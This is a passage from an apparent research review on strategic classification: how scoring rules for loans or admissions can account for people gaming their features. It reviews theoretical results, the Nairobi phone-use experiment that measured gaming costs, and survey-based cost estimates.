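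If the learner sees an applicant's natural features before choosing a rule, it can find the right rule among 1,000 candidates with at most ten mistakes. It ranks the remaining rules by how much the applicant would have to change their features to satisfy each one, and uses the rule in the middle. If this rule accepts a bad applicant, every rule that was easier to satisfy would have accepted them too, so the learner can discard the easier half. If it rejects a good applicant, the learner can discard the harder half.

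Most lenders have to set the rule first, which raises the worst case from ten mistakes to 999. Suppose each of the 1,000 rules accepts exactly one profile. If the lender tries the rule that accepts profile 7, the next applicant may be a bad one who naturally has profile 7, and this mistake eliminates only one rule. If the lender chooses rules at random, all 999 mistakes can still be forced, but it takes on the order of a million applicants.

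Even the favourable result relies on distance, because it assumes that anyone who can reach a far position can also reach every nearer one. This assumption fails if some people can obtain a certificate but not a second bank account, and others the reverse. Shao and colleagues show that the number of examples a learner needs can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidate rules, even if the learner sees everyone's features both before and after gaming.

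Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023) also studied the case where the learner does not know which moves each person can make. Their learner deploys a series of rules to find out, according to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023). Shao and colleagues note that this work has a stricter aim than their own, because a rule succeeds with a person only if it classifies them correctly and they do not game at all.

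A learner can observe natural behaviour by occasionally accepting everyone, which removes any reason to game. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) uses this idea in its algorithms. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the simplest version selects about 3% of applicants at random and tells them beforehand that they will be accepted unconditionally. A lender would therefore make about 300 loans without screening the applicants. Comparing these applicants with the rest would also show how much people change their features in response to the rule, but Hutton and colleagues assume the possible changes are known from the start. They argue that experts can often list these changes, and that results by Shao and colleagues rule out comparably strong guarantees when the possible changes are unknown.

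In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) get natural features from rejected applicants. In their model, applicants don't game their features unless doing so will get them accepted, so rejected applicants' features are unaltered, and the learner queries true labels only for them. This requires applicants to know the exact cut-off and the learner to know the cost of gaming, which Balcan and Beyhaghi assume is the same for everyone.

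Gaming can make learning impossible even when the cost is known exactly. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set of rules that is very easy to learn when nobody games and impossible to learn when everyone can move by the same known distance. A small version has three applicants, with natural values of 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and one rule for each possible group of them. The rule for the first and third applicants accepts only the values 1.101 and 3.101. The digits after the decimal point encode the group, so no two rules accept the same value, and without gaming a single accepted value identifies the rule.

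Once everyone can move by up to a third, the first applicant can reach 1.101 and the third can reach 3.101, so this rule accepts exactly those two. There is such a rule for every possible group of applicants, so knowing the correct decisions for the first two doesn't help predict the correct decision for the third. The full construction works for any number of applicants at once, so no fixed amount of data is enough to learn reliably.

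No lender would use rules like these. Filmus and colleagues prove that learning becomes possible again if both the rules and the possible moves can be described using only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear rules, ordinary decision trees and common neural networks. For the rules lenders use, estimating the costs correctly is the more pressing difficulty.

### How much a wrong estimate can hurt

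Trying out a series of rules may be impractical in financial regulation and unethical in school testing. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore ask what happens when a decision-maker must commit to one rule based on a cost estimate that may be wrong. They prove that for any two different cost matrices in a broad class, however similar, there is a population for which mistaking one for the other is disastrous.

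The construction gives good and bad applicants nearly the same score. Suppose good applicants naturally score 100.3, bad ones score 99.7, and acceptance is worth 90 shillings to each. A lender that believes a point costs 9 shillings thinks everyone can add up to 10 points. It sets the cut-off at 110, expecting only good applicants to reach it. If a point really costs 10 shillings, applicants can add only 9 points, and the lender rejects every good applicant.

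A lender who makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the cost can accept every applicant. If the lender believes that a point costs 10 shillings, it sets the cut-off at 109. But if a point really costs 9, the bad applicants can reach 109.7, and the lender accepts them along with the good ones. When half the applicants are good, either mistake makes the rule no more accurate than a coin toss. When only a tenth are good, underestimating the cost leads the lender to misclassify 10% of applicants, while overestimating it leads the lender to misclassify 90%.

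The result depends on choosing the population to suit the error. If good applicants scored 105 and bad ones 95, a cut-off of 110 would classify everyone correctly at either cost. The effect of a wrong estimate depends on how many people have natural scores close enough to the dividing line for the error to change their outcome.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a more ordinary population, in which the scores of good and bad applicants each follow a bell curve. If the two groups are equally large and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off misclassifies 15.9% of people. By their formula, an error in the estimated cost that misplaces the cut-off by a tenth of a standard deviation adds only 0.1 percentage points. Misplacing it by half a standard deviation adds 2.9 points, and misplacing it by a full standard deviation adds 10.3.

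An error of a given size in the estimated cost matters most for features that are easy to game. Suppose an applicant has 90 shillings to spend on changing a feature, and the lender overestimates the price of each unit of change by 0.10 shillings. If the true price is 10 shillings, the applicant can move the feature by 9 units, and the lender expects about 8.9. If the true price is 0.50 shillings, the applicant can move it by 180 units, and the lender expects only 150.

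A wrong cost estimate can do less harm when the rule sets an amount, such as the size of a loan. In the earlier worked example, half the people had a cost parameter of 1 and the rest could not game, and the best rule had a squared error of 0.14. Suppose the lender knows that half can game but believes their cost parameter is 2. It then gives the feature too much weight and lowers the intercept too little, and the error is about 0.22. If it believes the parameter is 0.5, it overcorrects, and the error is about 0.23. A naive rule has an error of 0.50, so a rule based on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still removes more than half the error.

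A lender that assumes gaming costs less than it probably does, in order to be safe, can end up rejecting good applicants. When it raises the cut-off to allow for gaming, good applicants have to game too, and some may be unable to afford it. The first lender in the cut-off example in effect made this assumption and rejected every good applicant.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a range of plausible costs and then the rule that performs best in the worst case across that range. The calculation is manageable for a linear rule because costs affect it only through one number, the most that people can add to their score before gaming costs more than acceptance is worth. With enough data and computation, the method comes close to the best achievable worst case, measured by a standard substitute for the error rate that is never lower than the error rate.

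This guarantee requires training data on natural behaviour and a range that contains the true cost. It may also be weak. In the example with closely spaced scores, suppose a tenth of applicants are good and the lender knows only that a point costs between 9 and 10 shillings. The lowest worst-case error the lender can guarantee is 10%, which it could also achieve by rejecting everyone. To get a better guarantee in this example, the lender would need to narrow the range by measuring the cost more precisely.

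### Costs that depend on earlier decisions

A rule can also change the cost of gaming it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

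In one model, a university sets an admissions rule in each of two successive years. It knows the first year's costs of gaming. The second year's costs will fall in a range that depends on the weights in the first rule, and the university will learn these costs before setting the second rule. It picks the first rule to minimise the first year's loss plus the worst loss it could face in the second year.

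Alhanouti and colleagues tested an approximate version on simulated applicants with two features, test scores and the number of extracurricular activities, drawn from published American data. They compared the results with those of a university that ignores how its first rule affects later costs. The table shows averages per 100 applicants in each year.

| | Planning ahead | Ignoring the effect |
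|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Applicants who gamed, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

Planning ahead made results slightly worse in the first year and much better in the second, mainly because the first rule had raised the cost of gaming. But the simulation drew the second year's costs from the same range the university had used for planning. The university was therefore right about how its decisions affect costs, and a real university could not count on being right.

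The costs were also assumptions, as in the spam test by Hardt and colleagues. Alhanouti and colleagues set the cost entry at 3 for test scores and 6 for activities, and describe activities as twice as costly to game. They support this with prices of about $100 to $1,400 for test preparation and $2,000 to $6,000 or more for several years of one activity. Those prices are consistent with any ratio from 1.4 to 60. They are also prices per course or activity, whereas the model uses the cost of moving a feature by one standard deviation, which depends on how much a course raises scores. Because the cost formula takes a square root, activities are only about 1.4 times as costly as test scores in the simulation.

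Giving a feature more weight could either raise or lower the cost of gaming it. The main simulation is based on the assumption that it lowers the cost. The test-preparation example suggests the opposite, since prices fell when colleges gave tests less weight. Alhanouti and colleagues also ran a version with the opposite assumption and some other changes to the costs, and planning ahead still led to fewer errors over the two years (40 against 67).

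Such simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions hold and that it keeps its advantage under certain changes to them, but they cannot show how much it costs a student to raise a test score by one standard deviation, or whether that cost rises or falls when a university gives the test more weight.

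## A field experiment that paid people to change their phone use

Björkegren and colleagues measured manipulation costs directly by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones and recording how much they changed. They worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a research organisation in the city, and started designing the experiment in 2017, according to an early version of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Busara recruited the 1,557 participants, all adults who owned smartphones, through its earlier studies and in the city's markets.

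Each participant installed an app that worked much like a digital lender's. It ran in the background and logged the time of each call and text, the length of each call, the apps opened, the battery level and, about every five minutes, the phone's location. The researchers used these logs to calculate more than 1,000 features for each person in each week, such as the number of texts sent after 6 pm.

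Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they sent people money instead. The average weekly payment was close to $4.80, the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time. Someone who means to repay a loan gains less from it than from a gift of the same size, so the payments were probably a stronger incentive than a small loan would have been.

### A random price for each action

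Every Wednesday the app invited participants to join that week's challenge. They saw the terms only after agreeing, so nobody could turn down an offer because it looked unprofitable. They could still fail to upload their data at the end of the week, and the analysis leaves out the weeks with missing uploads.

Each participant's first week was a control week, in which they received a fixed sum whatever they did with their phones. For the rest of the first 19 weeks, a weekly lottery assigned about a third of participants to the control condition and the others to a payment tied to one feature, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 pm.

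The researchers chose a base rate for each feature, and the lottery also assigned participants either a payment of one, two, four or eight times that rate or a penalty of one or two times it. Under a penalty, people started the week with a lump sum and lost part of it with every action. Comparing each person's control weeks with their paid weeks separates natural behaviour from gaming.

The weekly payment had a floor of 50 shillings and a ceiling of 1,000 (250 until October 2019), and these limits weakened some of the incentives. One offer paid 100 shillings minus 3 for every call received in working hours. After 17 calls the payment reached its floor, and further calls did not reduce it. The researchers also set the highest rate for each feature so that someone at the 90th percentile of ordinary use would reach the ceiling without changing their behavior. The response formula assumes that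 every extra action earns the same amount. Where that was false, people had less reason to respond than the formula assumes, so the estimated cost is too high.

The researchers could not afford to test all 1,000 features. They picked those that helped predict traits such as income in control weeks, along with similar features that looked harder or easier to game, and published costs for 64 features.

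### From phone logs to cost parameters

The estimation starts from an equation for one feature of one person in one week:

behaviour = natural behaviour + week effect + γ · β / c + leftover

The third term is the earlier response formula, β / c, multiplied by the person's gaming ability, γ. For the same payment, someone with a γ of 2 changes their phone use twice as much as someone with a γ of 1. The week effect covers anything that affects everyone at once, such as extra calls before a holiday. The leftover covers everything else, such as a week in which someone's phone broke.

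The control weeks record natural behaviour because nobody was paid to change it. The third term is zero in those weeks, so a regression on them alone can estimate each person's usual level and the shift that everyone shared each week.

The researchers estimated the costs using the generalised method of moments. This method chooses the parameter values that bring certain averages in the data as close as possible to zero, which is what they should be if the model is right. Because a lottery set the payments, whatever the equation leaves unexplained should be unrelated to how much a person could earn. If each unexplained amount is multiplied by that week's payment, the average of the results should therefore be zero.

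Suppose people with a γ of 1 send 30 texts more than usual in weeks that pay 1 cent a text, and 50 more in an equal number of weeks that pay 2 cents. If each cent brings b extra texts, the leftovers are 30 − b and 50 − 2b. The condition is

1 · (30 − b) + 2 · (50 − 2b) = 0

which gives b = 26 and a cost parameter of 1/26, or about 0.038. The formula then predicts 4 texts too few at the lower rate and 2 too many at the higher one, and the two mistakes cancel once the payments weight them.

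The real problem has more conditions than unknowns, so no set of costs satisfies all of them exactly. The researchers gave the conditions equal weight and added a penalty that pulls every estimate towards an infinite cost, which means no response. The penalty biases the estimates but makes them less erratic. To set its strength, they estimated costs on two thirds of the participants, predicted the behaviour of the remaining third, and kept the penalty strength that gave the best predictions.

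The researchers set the interactions between features to zero, although the raw data contain some hints of them. Paying people for missed incoming calls raised the number of texts they sent by about 4 for each cent offered, perhaps because they texted their friends to ask for a call. But only 5.4% of the interactions were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce if none existed. The experiment was too small to tell whether the interactions were absent or modest.

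Gaming ability has two parts. One depends on whether a person described their own technical skills as advanced. The other is specific to each person and compares their actual change in phone use with the change the equation predicts. If the equation predicts 20 extra texts and someone sends 40 extra, that week suggests an ability of 2. The researchers averaged these ratios over each person's paid weeks and then shrank the averages heavily, because a single week's texting varies for many other reasons.

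A computer can use these estimates to find the strategy-robust rule. For each set of candidate weights, it predicts how far each participant would shift each feature, applies the rule to the shifted features, and measures the error against the participant's known trait. It repeats this with gaming abilities drawn at random from the estimated spread, because a lender would not know how good a new applicant was at gaming. The robust rule has the lowest average error. The naive rule was fitted with LASSO to data from the control weeks. Both kinds of rule could use at most three features, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen.

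#### When nobody's natural behaviour is on record

A lender whose rule is already in use has no control weeks. For this case, Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of the method that estimates natural behaviour and gaming costs together. The lender still has to vary the weight on every feature at random. The results also depend more on the model being right, because the lender never sees ungamed behaviour and has to infer it by subtracting the gaming the model predicts.

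Another version suits lenders who see each applicant once. It replaces the person's own baseline with the average for everyone, and relies on the lottery to make people with different payments comparable. To test it, the researchers kept one randomly chosen paid week per participant, estimated the costs, and repeated this many times. Averaged across these draws, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data, so one observation per person may be enough to rank features. Individual draws were much less dependable and revealed little about who is good at gaming them. In the full data, people with advanced skills were slightly better at gaming, but 69% of the draws gave a lower estimate for this group, and the average estimate had the opposite sign.

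### What the costs mean

The cost parameters are in cents per action squared, because the quadratic formula multiplies them by the square of the change. An "action" is one unit of the feature, such as one text for texts sent or one second for average call length.

| Feature | Cost parameter | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
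| Average call length (seconds) | 3,108,632 | 0.0000003 |

At 1 cent per text, the model implies about 29 extra texts in a week, which would earn the sender 29 cents and cost about 14 cents in money, time and bother. The differences between types of action are just as large when the number of actions is fixed. Ten extra texts cost less than 2 cents, ten extra calls made cost 24 cents, and ten extra calls received cost about 56 cents.

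Most of the ranking is unsurprising. Texts are easier to add than calls, and calls made are easier to add than calls received, which need someone else's help. That help seems easy to get for texts, however, since the cost parameter for texts received is 0.037, almost the same as for texts sent.

These numbers can be checked against a simpler regression that compares behaviour across randomly assigned payments without using the cost model. Björkegren and colleagues report this regression for several features in their October 2025 draft, and the results for four of them can be compared with the final costs.

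| Feature | Direct estimate per cent of payment | Standard error | Implied by the cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 24.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 |
| Weekend calls with non-contacts | 1.23 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| People called in working hours | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Outgoing calls that went unanswered | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two methods broadly agree, but the direct estimates are so imprecise that they are also consistent with many other values. The estimate for texts is compatible with anything from a fall of 7 to a rise of 56, and none of the four estimates is statistically significant by itself. A joint test across features does reject the hypothesis that nobody responded to payment (p < 0.001), so the experiment is much better evidence that people game the features than of how much they game any one of them.

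The very high costs should not be taken literally. An estimate of 3.1 million cents per second squared implies that adding ten seconds to one's average call costs about $1.55 million, when anyone can do it by staying on the line. The estimate is so high because average call length did not clearly rise when the researchers paid for it, and the penalty then pushed the estimated response towards zero. An earlier round of estimation, in January 2020, put the same parameter at 741, more than 4,000 times lower. The researchers later found that their search had stopped at a set of costs that was not the best available, and they improved the procedure. The low costs are reasonably stable, since the parameter for texts sent was 0.035 both times and the one for calls made fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. A cost in the thousands or millions means little more than that no response was detected, so these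 estimates don't show that a feature at 3 million is harder to game than one at 20,000.

Some features also have limits that the quadratic formula ignores. Someone who already uses WhatsApp every day cannot increase the number of days they use it, so paying them for each day of use will have no effect. The formula then gives a high cost estimate, and a lender might wrongly conclude that an applicant who rarely opens WhatsApp would find it hard to use it more often.

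### How much people differ

People who called their technical skills advanced were about 9% better at gaming than the rest, but this self-rating did not explain most of the estimated differences in gaming ability. Overall, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a feature as someone at the 10th.

That twofold spread depends heavily on how much the researchers shrank the personal estimates, so it is not purely a measurement. They calculated each raw estimate by dividing the observed shift by the predicted shift. When a feature's cost is in the millions, the predicted shift is nearly zero, so the ratio can be enormous. They then multiplied each person's raw deviation by a small number. For most of the experiment they used 0.005, because in simulations it made the robust rules noticeably different from the naive ones. For the final analysis they used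 one millionth, because it came closest to reproducing the rules they had already used.

The last stage of the experiment, in which participants faced complete rules, gives the setting some support. Björkegren and colleagues tested how well different versions of their model ranked those rules by their error once participants could see them. A version with no personal differences did about as badly as assuming that nobody would respond, and a version with very large differences also did badly. The best value was slightly below the one they had chosen. This fits the theory that unequal gaming ability, more than gaming itself, makes a rule inaccurate.

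#### Testing the two assumptions

If costs are quadratic, doubling the payment should double the response. The researchers put all the features on a common scale and plotted how much people changed their behavior against how much they could earn. The result was close to a straight line. People responded less to penalties than to payments, although few participants faced penalties, so this part of the line is uncertain. The payment floor may explain some of this weaker response, since people who had already lost the most they could had no further reason to cut back. A plot that pools dozens of features can look straight even when some, such as whether a person used Twitter at all, plainly do not fit the quadratic formula.

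The model also assumes that a person's gaming ability is the same for every feature, so someone who is twice as good as average at adding texts is also twice as good at adding calls. If so, the differences between people in how far they shift a feature should be proportional to the average shift, and they nearly were. But the same pattern would appear if different people were good at gaming different features, as long as the spread in ability was similar for each feature. The difference matters to a lender because distortions add up across a rule's features when the same people are good at gaming all of them. If different people are good at gaming different features, some of the distortions cancel out, and gaming harms a rule with several features less than the model predicts.

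### Paying people for looking rich or clever

The last stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020 and resembled a real scoring system. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had some trait, such as a high income, whereas earlier they had earned money for particular actions. The payment was a smooth function of the features, so a small change in phone use brought a small change in pay.

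Each participant faced either a naive or a robust rule, which was either hidden or visible, with both conditions chosen at random. Those with a hidden rule saw only the name of the trait. The others saw the formula in words, with a set number of shillings added for every ten calls and a set number subtracted for every ten texts, and could try different amounts on a calculator with sliders. People who had seen a rule for a trait never later got a hidden rule for that trait.

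Visible rules changed the direction of people's behaviour. With a visible rule, 75% of the estimated changes went the way the rule rewarded. With a hidden rule, only 39% did, and the statistically significant changes were more often in the wrong direction (21%) than in the right one (14%). People evidently had their own theories of how a rich or clever person uses a phone, and many were wrong. For income, people with a hidden rule tended to send more texts, although the naive rule reduced the payment for texts. That estimate is too noisy to rely on alone.

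To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each payment with the payment the person's actual trait would have justified. For a yes-or-no trait, the justified payment was either nothing or 1,000 shillings, about $10. For income and other quantities, it rose in proportion to the trait, up to 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. The error is the square root of the average squared difference, in dollars. The table gives the averages over all traits, with the predictions from the October 2025 draft.

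| | Naive rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted for visible rules | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Observed, hidden rules | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Observed, visible rules | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rules, the robust rules had an error 11% lower than the naive rules, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). They also paid out less, an average of $3.54 a week compared with $3.96. When the rules were hidden, the robust rules were ahead by 7 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

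The income rule, Björkegren and colleagues' main example, is weak evidence for the robust method by itself. When participants could see the rule, the error was $3.68 for the naive version and $3.48 for the robust one, but the comparison uses only 164 person-weeks and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.495). The case for the robust method depends on the pooled result.

#### Which traits produced the gain

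The pooled result covers eight traits. The researchers chose them partly because their naive and robust rules were clearly different, a criterion that was not in the preregistered plan. They acknowledge that this favours traits whose rules are sensitive to gaming, and that the traits may not be representative. The p-value does not account for this selection, because it treats the rules as fixed and reflects only how the result might vary with a different set of participants. A lender interested in a trait of its own choosing should probably expect a gain smaller than 11%.

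Phone use also poorly predicted the traits one might care about most. The features explained about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence (a score above the median on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns). An R² of 0.03 lowers the typical error by only about 1.5% compared with giving everyone the same payment. For intelligence, about half the participants scored above the median, so paying everybody $5 gives an error of about $5. The naive rule's error without gaming was $4.97. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to observing a small and fairly uniform group of people only briefly.

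This makes it harder to apply the results to lending. A policymaker who wanted to predict income in this group could have ignored the phones, with almost no loss in accuracy and no risk of gaming. The robust method is most useful when dropping the features would substantially reduce accuracy, and the income and intelligence results are not a test of that case.

Some of the other traits were closer to the features. Three of the eight measured phone use in the participant's first week: the number of texts sent, an index of calls and texts, and an index of how many people the participant had contacted. A fourth was the number of texts that participants said they had received in a week. These traits suit the experiment because nothing a person does in December can change how many texts they sent in their first week. They are also unusual, because a rule for predicting past texting will rely on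 present texting, which is the easiest feature to game. The income rules differed by only $0.19 and the average gap was $0.51, so some other rules must have had larger gaps. The rules for traits based on phone use are likely candidates.

Other problems probably worked against the robust rules. The gaming costs used during the experiment were not the best fit to the data, and until the last week a mistake in the formula for gaming ability slightly distorted the rules. Under the final model, the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement possible with the best robust rule. Upload failures affected the first two weeks of this stage, and the researchers dropped one later week after the server stopped recording data.

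Many participants had practised some of the same actions for money in earlier weeks, and the cost estimates came partly from these people. This could have affected the comparison, so the researchers repeated it using only participants who had never been paid for any feature in the rule they faced. With the rules visible, the errors were $4.68 and $4.11, nearly the same as before.

#### A model that expected too much gaming

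The model's predictions were nearly right for the robust rules but far off for the naive ones. It predicted that making the naive rules visible would raise their error from $3.66 to $7.78 (or $7.81, in the August 2026 appendix), but the observed error was $4.64. Compared with control weeks, the naive rules' error rose about a quarter as much as the model had predicted.

There are several possible reasons. The researchers estimated the costs from weeks in which people had only one action to think about, and a formula with three features is harder to follow. The model assumes people keep earning with every extra text, but actual payments stopped at 1,000 shillings. If people differ in which features they can game, the model also overstates how much the distortions add up. The experiment does not show which of these mattered most. The researchers later replaced their January 2020 cost estimates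 with ones that fit better, but the earlier estimates had predicted $5.83 for the naive rules, which was closer to the actual result.

Björkegren and colleagues argue that the method can work without accurate predictions of this kind, because a designer mainly needs to know which rules to avoid. The model ranked the visible rules well even where it exaggerated their errors, so rough cost estimates may be enough. That seems reasonable for choosing between rules, and it fits the result that using an estimate off by a factor of two can still remove much of the error. Rough estimates are less useful to a lender deciding whether a rule is accurate enough to use at all, because that depends on the size of the error, not its rank.

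The same caution applies to simulations that use these costs. In one, the researchers repeatedly retrained a naive rule on the behaviour it had produced. After about four rounds it was nearly as accurate as the robust rule, and then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining. Retraining on real people's behaviour might well do less damage, because the simulated participants game more than the real ones did.

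### The price of letting people see the rule

Because the lottery varied whether people could see a rule, the experiment also measures how much transparency reduces accuracy. Showing people the naive rules raised the error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Replacing a hidden naive rule with a visible robust one raised it by only 9.3%, to $4.13. Robust rules therefore removed 59% of the increase in error from transparency.

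The standard errors are large (5.9 percentage points for the first figure, 4.2 for the second and 18.7 for the third), so the share removed could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. The result also depends on the starting point. If a lender already had a hidden robust rule, publishing it would raise its error by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13. In their 2023 version, Björkegren and colleagues put the losses in accuracy at 17% for the naive rules and 6% for the robust ones. The later figures are higher, but in both versions the robust rules lost well under half as much accuracy as the naive ones.

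The 23% figure is less certain than the comparison between visible rules. Among participants who had never been paid for the features in their rule, the naive rules had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when visible. This apparent benefit of transparency is probably noise, since the hidden figure has a standard error of $0.45. The measured cost of transparency nonetheless disappears in this group, while the robust rules keep their advantage when rules are visible.

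Before publishing a rule, a lender would like to know how much doing so will raise the rule's error, since it cannot make the rule secret again. The model can forecast this using only people's natural behaviour and the costs of changing it. For the robust rules, the final cost estimates imply that visibility raises the error by 9.8%, very close to the observed 9.3%. But the researchers settled on those estimates after the experiment. The estimates they had in January 2020 imply a rise of about 4%.

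## Surveys, expert forecasts and market prices as measures of cost

The Nairobi experiment took months and more than 1,500 participants to measure the costs of changing 64 features. A lender that needs only rough estimates might get them with less effort by asking people how hard each feature is to change, or by looking up what someone charges to change it.

### Forecasting how far people would move

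In early 2020 Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a survey could measure the cost of gaming. They surveyed 158 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 13 experts from fields such as development economics and machine learning. In a typical question, respondents read that people usually send 55 texts a week, then forecast how many those people would send in a week when they were paid 2 cents per text. The survey covered the 13 features used in the main scoring rules and five others chosen at random. Workers earned $2, plus 20 cents for every forecast within 25% of the experimental result, and the most accurate expert won $50.

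If costs are quadratic, a payment of β that moves a feature by d implies a cost parameter of β/d. The researchers made this calculation for each respondent and averaged the results:

survey cost = average of β / max(0.001, predicted change)

The 0.001 avoids division by zero when someone predicts no change. The table compares the results with the experimental costs for the features in the income and intelligence rules.

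| Feature | Survey cost | Experimental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 3.8 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 5.6 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts | 3.8 | 0.057 |
| Calls made | 5.4 | 0.48 |
| Outgoing calls that went unanswered | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Calls with non-contacts | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Most texts received in a day | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The costs of these features varied by a factor of 100 in the experiment but only about 1.5 in the survey. Respondents correctly expected sending texts to be easier than making calls. But their answers implied that receiving texts was about as hard as calling strangers, while in the experiment receiving texts was almost as easy as sending them.

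Across all the features in the survey, Björkegren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of costs. With only 17 features (they dropped one because of a badly worded question), that estimate is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

They also write that respondents generally predicted lower costs than the experiment found. This seems to contradict the table, probably because the table leaves out the features with the highest experimental costs. The survey costs all lie between roughly 3 and 7, whereas the experimental costs were about 20,000 for average evening call length and 3.1 million for average call length. Respondents' costs were therefore too high for easy features and far below the experimental figures for the hardest ones, which dominate any average. Their statement is less accurate for the typical feature, since ten of the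 13 features in the main rules had experimental costs below 3.5. The highest experimental costs are also the least reliable, so they are weak evidence that respondents underestimated the costs of those features.

The averaging formula may cause much of the compression. Suppose four respondents predict 40 extra texts at 2 cents each, and a fifth predicts none. Each of the first four predictions implies a cost of $0.0005, while the fifth implies $0.02/0.001 = $20, dividing by 0.001 rather than zero. The average is about $4, and would still be about $4 if the first four had predicted 400 extra texts. The formula gives the survey's costs of $3.8 to $5.9 when between 19% and 30% of respondents expect no increase, almost regardless of what the others expect.

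This calculation assumes that the survey costs are in dollars and that every question offered about 2 cents. The appendix labels the units inconsistently, so the narrow spread of the costs is better evidence than their level. Taking the median forecast for each feature before converting it to a cost would stop a few doubters from determining the result. In the example, the median forecast of 40 texts implies a cost of 0.05 cents.

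Some respondents made the opposite mistake and expected people to exploit every opportunity. One worker noted that 2 cents per second of calling comes to $1.20 a minute, while the call might cost 4 cents a minute, so anyone could phone a friend and leave the line open all day. A determined gamer could do this, but average call length in the experiment did not clearly rise when the researchers paid for it. Forecasters who work out the best available trick may underestimate the effort it takes to notice and use it.

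### What the forecasts were worth

A strategy-robust rule also requires an estimate of how much gaming ability varies. Björkegren and colleagues did not collect one in their survey, so they used the disagreement among respondents instead. This is a poor substitute, since two forecasters can disagree about the same typical person. But because their formula scales gaming ability in proportion to the survey costs, overestimating every cost by a factor of two also doubles every ability and leaves the predicted changes in behaviour the same. Errors in the relative costs of different features do not cancel out.

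They then fitted rules with the survey costs and used the experimental model to predict each rule's error once people could see it.

| Predicted error, visible rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Robust rule, survey costs | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust rule, experimental costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, the survey costs achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs did. Although the survey costs were compressed, they were enough to move the rule away from texts. The naive rule deducted 0.50 cents for each text sent and paid 0.14 cents for each text received, while the survey version deducted 0.33 cents and paid 0.01. The reward for each call made fell only from 0.66 cents to 0.59.

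For intelligence, the survey costs made the rule worse by 0.1 cents. This is a weak test of the survey, because even the experimental costs improved the rule by only 1.3 cents.

All these figures are simulated, because nobody paid participants under a rule based on survey costs. The model that produced them tended to overstate gaming of the naive rules, so the real gain for income could be smaller than 23 cents. The model also favors the experimental costs, because it uses them to predict behavior.

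Recruiting more experts might not improve such a survey much. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* describes an earlier forecasting study that used a similar method. Experts' predictions had smaller errors than non-experts' did, but the two groups ranked the results about equally well. The ranking matters most to a lender choosing between features.

### Comparing features instead of pricing them

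People may find it easier to say which of two changes is harder than to put a number on either. Research on algorithmic recourse, meaning advice on what a rejected applicant could change to reverse a decision, uses this idea. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) propose asking experts to compare features in pairs and converting the answers into costs with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each feature a difficulty score, h, and assumes that

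chance that i is judged harder than j = e^hᵢ / (e^hᵢ + e^hⱼ)

Suppose 75% of respondents say that raising their income is harder than opening another bank account. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If 75% also say that opening an account is harder than asking for a smaller loan, the model predicts that 90% would say raising their income is harder than asking for a smaller loan, even if nobody compared the two.

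A ranking of features from easiest to hardest to change does not always determine which of two plans is easier, as Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024) show in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*. In their example with four features, one plan changes the easiest and the hardest, and the other changes the two in between. The second plan is easier if the middle two features are nearly as easy to change as the easiest, but the first can be easier if they are closer to the hardest, even though the ranking is the same. Rawal and Lakkaraju also propose asking people to compare whole plans, since questions about single features can be absurd, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change.

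The main weakness of these scores for measuring gaming is that they reflect how consistently people agree on which action costs more. If everyone says that a call costs more than a text, the model gives them very different scores, even if the difference is one shilling. The scores also have no monetary unit. A lender could measure the costs for a few features in a small experiment and use comparisons to place the others between them, but it would need at least two known costs to set the scale and would have to assume a fixed relation between scores and money.

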